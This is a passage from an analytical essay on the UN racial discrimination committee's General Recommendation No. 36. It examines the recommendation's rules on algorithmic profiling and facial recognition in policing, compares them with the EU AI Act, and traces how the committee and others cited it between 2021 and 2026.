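The man's remedies are covered in other parts of the recommendation. The Committee asks for a complaints body independent of the police in paragraph 52 and for compensation in paragraph 54. Article 6 of the Convention itself obliges states to provide effective remedies for racial discrimination and the right to seek reparation. In paragraph 24, the Committee also encourages states to consider letting groups enforce their rights collectively, which would help when a fault shows up only across thousands of searches.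 But the man may never learn that software picked him out. The Committee asks for disclosure to the public, but paragraphs 58 to 69 contain no request that police inform the individual.

In paragraph 68, the Committee asks states to document cases of racial discrimination associated with artificial intelligence, along with prevention measures, sanctions and remedies, and to include this information in their reports to the Committee. Its members could then question a government about specifics. In paragraph 69, the Committee calls more generally for research and the sharing of good practice.

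### Reaching the companies

The Convention binds only states, so it places obligations on the government of the vendor in the example but not on the vendor itself. The Council of Europe's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* summarises Article 2 as requiring states to prohibit and end racial discrimination by "any persons, group or organization". States must therefore stop companies from discriminating, though the particular measures in the recommendation are advice on how to do so.

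In paragraph 63, the Committee asks states to make private companies' law enforcement systems comply with human rights standards, and to maintain codes of conduct that companies must follow. In paragraph 64, it calls for regulations requiring public bodies and companies to respect equality and human rights, avoid disparate impact, disclose whether law enforcement has access to private data about individuals, and follow the "precautionary principle". The Committee does not define this principle. The term comes from environmental law, where it usually means that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious harm. A strict regulator could take it to mean that vendors must show their software is safe before selling it.

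For companies, the Committee relied on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles describe a responsibility to respect human rights that applies to every company, in addition to national law and whether or not governments meet their own obligations. They create no new obligations in international law, and legal liability remains mostly a matter for national law. If the vendor sells to a state that ignores the recommendation, it still falls short of the Principles, but the man in the example could not sue on that basis alone.

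National law may also be hard to apply to the vendor. If the vendor is a foreign company, its home state has no general duty under human rights law to regulate what it does abroad, according to the commentary on Principle 2. This makes the buyer's contract more important. Principles 5 and 6 cover oversight of contractors and the use of purchasing to promote human rights, but the Committee did not include them in its list of relevant principles. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) later published a report on how states and businesses buy and deploy artificial intelligence.

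Paragraph 66 sets out the four parts of human rights due diligence. A vendor would first assess the harm its product might do, including its error rates for different groups and how the police plan to use it. It would then act on the findings, perhaps by retraining the software or disabling the riskiest settings. After the sale, it would track whether these measures work and report formally on the results. Principle 21 calls for formal reporting from companies whose work poses a risk of severe harm. The Committee wants it from every company that develops, sells or operates algorithmic profiling for law enforcement, in effect treating the whole industry as high-risk.

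The Committee asks states only to "encourage" this process, whereas Amnesty International and its co-drafters argued in 2018 that public authorities should require it of their suppliers. The Committee is oddly firmer about staffing, asking states to ensure that companies have a responsibility to involve people from several disciplines, such as sociology and law. A sociologist may well spot a bad assumption, but a mandatory assessment would do more to protect people from wrongful arrest.

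In paragraph 67 the Committee addresses companies directly, saying they should choose training data and design models in ways that prevent discrimination, build diverse teams, and "be open to" independent audits. The 2018 declaration was also stricter about audits, calling on developers to have systems audited if they pose a significant risk of human rights abuses.

The paragraph's final and strongest demand is that companies "should not sell or deploy" a system if the risk of discrimination or another human rights violation is too high or impossible to mitigate. The declaration has almost the same sentence but mentions only deployment. Adding "sell" matters because in policing, companies usually sell the systems and the police deploy them. The Committee also added that the risk may come from a state's planned or foreseeable use. A company should therefore refuse to sell even very accurate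 software to a government that intends to track a minority with it. The weakness is that the company decides whether the risk is too high, even though it profits from the sale.

### No bans and no threshold

When an assessment finds that a technology carries a high risk of discrimination or other violations, the Committee asks states in paragraph 62 to "take measures to avoid the use" of it. That is softer than telling them not to use it, and the Committee did not explain what counts as high risk. It also did not ask states to prohibit any of the technologies covered in the artificial intelligence section.

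Two officials could assess the police force's software differently and both say they had followed paragraph 62. Suppose the force makes 10,000 searches a year for people who are not in the database, 2,000 of them for minority people. If the false candidate rate is 2 per cent for minority people and 0.1 per cent for others, the software produces 40 false leads in the minority searches and 8 in the rest. One official could call the risk low because only 48 of the 10,000 searches, or 0.48 per cent, produce a false lead. The other could point out that the rate is 20 times as high for minority people, who account for a fifth of the searches but 83 per cent of the false leads.

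One numerical limit for all software and all countries would have made little sense, but the Committee could have asked each government to publish its own limit before buying software. That would have made it harder for governments to adjust the limit to fit the product.

Paragraph 51 creates the opposite problem by asking states to "guard against" automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's behaviour, reliability, location or movements. That describes most predictive policing and risk scoring, which paragraphs 58 to 62 allow under conditions. The Committee took the wording from Article 3(4) of the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing, which only defines profiling. The directive's rules are in Article 11, which bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. It also bars decisions with adverse legal effects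 that are based solely on automated processing, unless a law permits them and gives people at least a right to human intervention. The Committee adopted the definition but neither rule, though the second would have supplied the human review that its artificial intelligence section lacks.

The best way to reconcile the paragraphs is to read "guard against" as a call for caution. UN editors moved the wording slightly toward this reading. The advance version, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36*, has "guard against automated processing", which the editors changed to "forms of automated processing", suggesting that some forms are acceptable. They did not correct an error in paragraph 67, also present in the advance version, where a cross-reference wrongly refers companies to a passage on hate speech.

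### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans software that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left them unchanged.

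| | EU AI Act | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a person will offend | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality traits | General safeguards; avoid if high-risk |
| Forecasting where crime will happen | Outside the ban | Same safeguards as for individuals |
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with three exceptions | Impact assessment; consider a pilot |
| Approval for each live use | A judge or independent authority, normally in advance | No such requirement |
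| Decisions based only on the software's output | Not allowed for live facial recognition if they have adverse legal effects | No rule |

The EU is stricter on live facial recognition. Even for permitted purposes, police need a national law that allows it, a fundamental rights impact assessment and, except in urgent cases, prior registration of the system. In urgent cases they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

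The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when three conditions are all met, which sets a high bar. Much of the narrowness comes from the word "solely", which also limited the Committee's 2005 guidance on stops and arrests. The ban also exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The Committee's safeguards have no such exemption, and they also cover neighbourhood forecasts.

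The Committee also goes further than the Act on outside scrutiny. It wants researchers and campaigners to see the code, while the amended Article 77 of the Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation. The July 2026 amendments address a point about bias testing that the Committee overlooked, by allowing developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

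If the imagined police force were in the EU, its station cameras would already fall under the AI Act's rules on live facial recognition. The Act's ban covers only "real-time" systems, so the force's searches of stored photographs would instead come under the duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the vendor had already put the same model on the market by then and did not significantly change its design, the force and the vendor would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

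## How the recommendation has been used, 2021 to 2026

The Committee applies the recommendation mainly by citing it to states whose reports it reviews. In August 2024, it cited the recommendation to the United Kingdom when addressing artificial intelligence and facial recognition. The Committee cannot fine a government or stop a police force from buying software.

### The United Kingdom's review

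On the second day of the review, Committee member Stamatia Stavrinaki asked what the United Kingdom had done to adopt the guidelines in No. 36, "including with regard to algorithmic profiling". According to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3092nd meeting* (2024), she asked this in the middle of a long list of questions that also covered searches without suspicion, strip searches of children, police misconduct and the treatment of ethnic minority officers. She did not name a police force, a product or a test result, so a delegation could easily pass over the question.

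The delegation answered with figures on stops and arrests in England and Wales. In 2022/23, Black people were 2.2 times as likely as white people to be arrested, down from 2.6 times two years earlier. Officials also described the rules on strip searches and the bodies that handle complaints. The summary contains no answer on algorithmic profiling. The closest was a Scottish representative's remark that Police Scotland and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner were about to consult the public on live facial recognition, to ensure that any police use would be proportionate and ethical. Police in England and Wales had already been using the technology to scan crowds for years. Stavrinaki spoke several more times that morning, on sentencing, joint prosecutions and health, but did not repeat her question. The delegation promised additional written information after the meeting.

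Two other answers related to the recommendation's demands, though nobody at the meeting made the connection. A representative of Northern Ireland said that police there routinely carry out "community impact assessments" of significant operations. The Committee uses the same phrase in paragraph 60, but British police were using it well before 2020, so the shared wording isn't evidence of influence. Another official, answering a question about British companies abroad, said the government takes a voluntary approach to human rights due diligence. Under that approach, a vendor of police software can skip the checks in paragraph 66. The approach is also hard to fault under the recommendation, because the Committee asks states only to "encourage" companies to carry out those checks.

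Six days later the Committee adopted its findings, published as *Concluding observations on the combined twenty-fourth to twenty-sixth periodic reports* (2024). At the end of paragraph 35, on criminal justice, it expressed concern about biometric surveillance in policing and the higher risk of discrimination against ethnic minorities. In paragraph 36(d) it asked the United Kingdom to ensure that the "design, development, deployment and use" of artificial intelligence and biometric surveillance, including facial recognition, comply with human rights standards, in line with No. 36. The Committee misdated the recommendation to 2021 there, but gave the correct date in paragraph 32.

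The reference to No. 36 lets a campaigner argue that the Committee expects impact assessments, public disclosure and independent oversight, all of which are in the recommendation. Without it, paragraph 36(d) would contain little more than an instruction to the government to obey human rights law. But the Committee left readers to infer those measures from No. 36. It did not ask for a test of any system, and it did not name predictive policing or risk scores, though "artificial intelligence systems" is broad enough to include them. The government could point to a new code of practice and say it had responded. In the same paragraph, the Committee was much more specific about tasers, asking the United Kingdom to explicitly prohibit their use against children.

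The Committee's less conspicuous request in paragraph 14(d) may be more useful to someone challenging police software. It asked for compulsory, published equality impact assessments and better implementation of the public sector equality duty, including in law enforcement. This duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect racial equality. In August 2020, three months before the Committee adopted No. 36, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to check properly whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant could rely on the Act, whereas the Convention is not directly applicable in British law, as the Committee noted with concern.

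The timetable has also weakened paragraph 36. The Committee asked for a progress report within a year on protest, counter-terrorism and the treatment of the Windrush generation, Caribbean migrants whom officials had wrongly detained or deported. It did not ask for one on facial recognition, but it listed paragraph 36 among those of "particular importance", so the government should give details in its next full report. That report is due on 6 April 2028, more than three and a half years after Stavrinaki asked her question.

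In December 2025 the British Home Office published laboratory tests of the algorithm police use for facial recognition searches and opened a consultation on a new legal framework for the technology. Both steps fit paragraph 36(d), but that does not show that the Committee prompted them. The government was also under pressure from the British data protection regulator, which has legal powers over the police.

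### Human officers in other reviews

In the same findings on Britain, the Committee also used the recommendation in a more conventional way. In paragraph 32, which does not mention software, it cited Nos. 31 and 36 together and asked for a ban on racial profiling, limits on stop and search, and an independent body to investigate complaints.

The Committee took the same approach to India in August 2026. In *Concluding observations on the combined twentieth and twenty-first periodic reports of India* (2026), it expressed concern about the profiling of several groups, including Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), tribal peoples and people of African descent. Citing No. 36, it recommended a law that bans and punishes profiling, an independent body to receive complaints, and prompt investigations. The citation supports these requests, but the Committee could have made nearly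 all of them without No. 36, because it had been asking states for such measures long before 2020.

The two paragraphs on profiling in India do not mention facial recognition. Yet two years earlier, the Special Rapporteur on racism had written in a UN report that the Indian government had invested heavily in the technology and that the Delhi police's system was reportedly accurate in only 2 per cent of cases. That figure appears to date from 2018, when the police were using the system to look for missing children. It is therefore a poor guide to current software, but it was a good reason to ask for newer results. India's previous review had been in 2007, so this was the Committee's first opportunity in 19 years.

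Elsewhere in its findings on India, the Committee complained that the government lacks separate statistics on many ethnic groups and on non-citizens. Without these statistics, it is also harder to check police software for bias against these groups.

The Committee also dealt with profiling in four of the six countries it reviewed in April and May 2026: Cuba, Serbia, Slovenia and Uzbekistan. *CERD 117th session summary* (2026), by the international anti-racism organisation IMADR, lists the topic headings of all six sets of findings, and none refers to algorithms or facial recognition. A list of headings can miss such content, though. The passage on artificial intelligence in the British findings, for example, appears under "Criminal justice system and juvenile justice system".

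A 2025 Slovenian law on public safety expanded police powers and provided for "security risk areas", and the Committee was concerned about its effect on Roma communities. The law resembles predictive policing, except that a legal designation replaces the computer's forecast. Extra patrols in a designated area could set off the feedback loop described in paragraph 33 of the recommendation. According to IMADR, the Committee called for a review of the law and for safeguards against over-policing. It also selected the subject for early follow-up, which it had not done for facial recognition in the United Kingdom.

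### Immigration enforcement in the United States

In February 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cited No. 36 in a request under the Committee's faster procedure for urgent situations. The US government had sent more than 3,000 federal agents to Minneapolis and St Paul for an immigration operation that began in December 2025. The ACLU asked the Committee to demand an end to what it called systematic profiling of Somali and Latino residents. In one of the sworn accounts supporting the request, agents violently arrested a Latino man outside his workplace while he repeated that he was a US citizen, but left alone a white colleague who had yelled at them.

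The ACLU used the recommendation for one necessary step in its legal argument. Article 5 of the Convention guarantees equality before the law but does not mention racial profiling, so the ACLU quoted the Committee's statement in No. 36 that profiling is incompatible with that right. It also supported this step with the Committee's guidance on non-citizens and on people of African descent, and with the Committee's criticism of American police in 2008, 2014 and 2022.

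The ACLU did not quote No. 36's definition of profiling, the part that would have added most. In September 2025, the US Supreme Court had allowed immigration agents in Los Angeles to continue stops that a lower court had restricted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could be a "relevant factor" alongside others. Quoting the definition's words "to any degree", which Moeckli considers too broad, would have shown how American practice conflicts with the Committee's guidance.

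The ACLU did not raise the use of software either, although 404 Media had reported in 2025 that immigration agents were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by their faces. An agent who picks someone out by appearance and then scans their face combines the two kinds of profiling that the Committee described, and the request would have been a good place to say so.

In March 2026, the Committee issued a decision on the United States. Dawn's *Trump’s ‘racist hate speech’ fuelling rights abuses* quotes its concern about the "systematic use of racial profiling" by immigration officers. The decision, which is not legally binding, urged the government to suspend enforcement at and near schools, hospitals and religious institutions, according to Sentinel Colorado's *UN panel says racist hate speech by Trump and other US leaders* (2026). The Committee also called on the United States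 to bring its laws and policies fully into line with the Convention (UN Geneva, 2026).

The Committee responded promptly to a serious situation, but this is weak evidence that No. 36 has changed anything. The Committee had first criticised racial profiling by American law enforcement in 2008, twelve years before adopting the recommendation, and could have reached the same conclusion from the Convention and its own earlier findings.

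### Complaints and courts

An individual complaint would be a much better test of the passages on algorithms, because the Committee would have to decide whether a particular match or risk score had breached the Convention. But nobody can bring one in some of the countries where the question is most pressing. The United Kingdom has not accepted the Committee's complaints procedure, though the Committee again encouraged it to do so in 2024. Nor has it ratified the protocol that allows complaints to the Human Rights Committee, which decided the *Williams Lecraft* case. A Londoner whom police wrongly arrest because of a facial recognition match therefore cannot complain to either committee. The United States and India have not accepted these procedures either.

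National courts could also use No. 36. Moeckli cites a 2006 judgment in Botswana and a 2011 judgment in Israel as examples of judges invoking the Committee's general recommendations. Both are much older than No. 36, but they show that a judge may find such guidance persuasive without being bound by it. Its weight will depend on the legal system. India's Supreme Court has held that courts may apply international norms consistent with constitutional rights, even if parliament has not written them into law. A lawyer in Delhi could therefore use the Convention, and No. 36 as a guide to its meaning, more directly than a lawyer in London.

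Regional courts had also condemned profiling without relying on the recommendation. Moeckli cites judgments by the European Court of Human Rights against Romania in 2019 and by the Inter-American Court against Argentina in August 2020. The European Court went further in *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), which concerned a Black Swiss man whom police had stopped at Zurich's main station. It held that the Swiss courts had not properly examined whether race played a part in the stop, and that the government had not rebutted a presumption of discrimination.

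*Wa Baile* did not involve an algorithm, so the judges did not rule on policing algorithms, the subject on which No. 36 is most original. The ruling could still matter for them, because someone singled out by a secret risk score has even less chance of proving the reason than someone stopped by an officer. If judges presumed discrimination in such a case, the police would lose unless they could explain the score.

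### The Special Rapporteur's report on artificial intelligence

The most telling omission is in a 20-page report on artificial intelligence and racial discrimination, published in June 2024 by the UN's own Special Rapporteur on racism. The report, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (Ashwini K.P., 2024), never cites No. 36, although it covers facial recognition, predictive policing and reoffending scores and devotes several paragraphs to the Convention.

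Much of her account resembles the Committee's, including the feedback loop in predictive policing, the problem of proxies and the difficulty of challenging opaque systems. But she also used some of the same evidence, such as ProPublica's investigation of risk scores and the "Gender Shades" study, so the resemblance does not show that she was following the Committee. The earlier UN work she did cite, repeatedly, was the 2020 report by her predecessor, E. Tendayi Achiume, which the Committee had also drawn on.

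Ashwini gave examples of harm that the Committee's account lacked. In 2019 police in New Jersey arrested a Black man after a facial recognition error. He reportedly spent ten days in jail and faced up to 25 years in prison, and the authorities took almost a year to drop the case despite evidence that cleared him. She also cited a study which found that 90 per cent of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazilian cities were of African descent. That figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because it could reflect faulty matching, the make-up of the police's wanted lists or the location of the cameras, and each would need a different remedy.

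National human rights institutions also contributed evidence. The Australian Human Rights Commission told Ashwini K.P. about a programme in New South Wales that used an algorithm to identify people at risk of offending. The programme reportedly led to a disproportionate number of police contacts with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people before the police abandoned it. The Committee wanted such institutions to gather this kind of evidence, but in her report Ashwini K.P. uses it to support an argument based on the Convention and Achiume's work.

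Ashwini's requests to governments are firmer than the Committee's in several places where No. 36 is weak:

| | The recommendation (2020) | Ashwini K.P. (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights due diligence | States should "encourage" companies to do it | A legal duty, completed before deployment |
| Limits on bias | No threshold | Testing protocols and thresholds |
| Systems with unacceptable risks | "Take measures to avoid the use" | Consider prohibiting them |
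| Challenging a decision | No human review required in the section on artificial intelligence | Accessible appeals with human review |
| Fields covered | Law enforcement | Also education and health care |

A government drafting a law on police software would find the 2024 report more useful on these points, but the Committee's text is more detailed on procurement and on the supervision of police pilot projects. The two documents would have been stronger if Ashwini had connected them, because the Committee speaks as the Convention's monitoring body, while a Special Rapporteur reports to the Human Rights Council as an individual expert.

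The subject had received even less attention in the UN's separate work on governing artificial intelligence. In December 2023, three years after the Committee adopted No. 36, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published an interim report. Ashwini regretted that the report did not specifically mention racial bias or discrimination.

### How well the early praise has held up

Scholars praised the passages on algorithms from the start. Four days after the recommendation was adopted, Keane called them "highly innovative" on Völkerrechtsblog and said they should inform standards for technology companies. Moeckli wrote in 2022 that the Committee "breaks new ground" on artificial intelligence, but that much of its advice on matters such as police training and recruitment repeated what other bodies had already said.

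Both were judging the text, and on that they were right, but neither could yet know whether anyone would use it.

Moeckli also expected the Committee's long list of demands to inform similar guidelines. Ashwini's report is one such set, but it drew on other sources. Keane's hope about companies has not been met in the British case either. Four years later, officials there described due diligence as voluntary, and no Committee member challenged them.

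In the British and Indian reviews, the Committee made more use of the parts of the recommendation that Moeckli found familiar. It asked both governments for a ban on profiling, an independent complaints body and proper investigations, but it used the new material on algorithms in only one subparagraph, addressed to the United Kingdom. This is most likely because the Committee's members depend heavily on what governments and campaigners tell them. Stops, strip searches and shootings leave witnesses, while a biased search of a police database may leave none. The worst figures on the British algorithm became public only 16 months after the review, so Stavrinaki asked the right question in August 2024 without yet having the evidence to press it.
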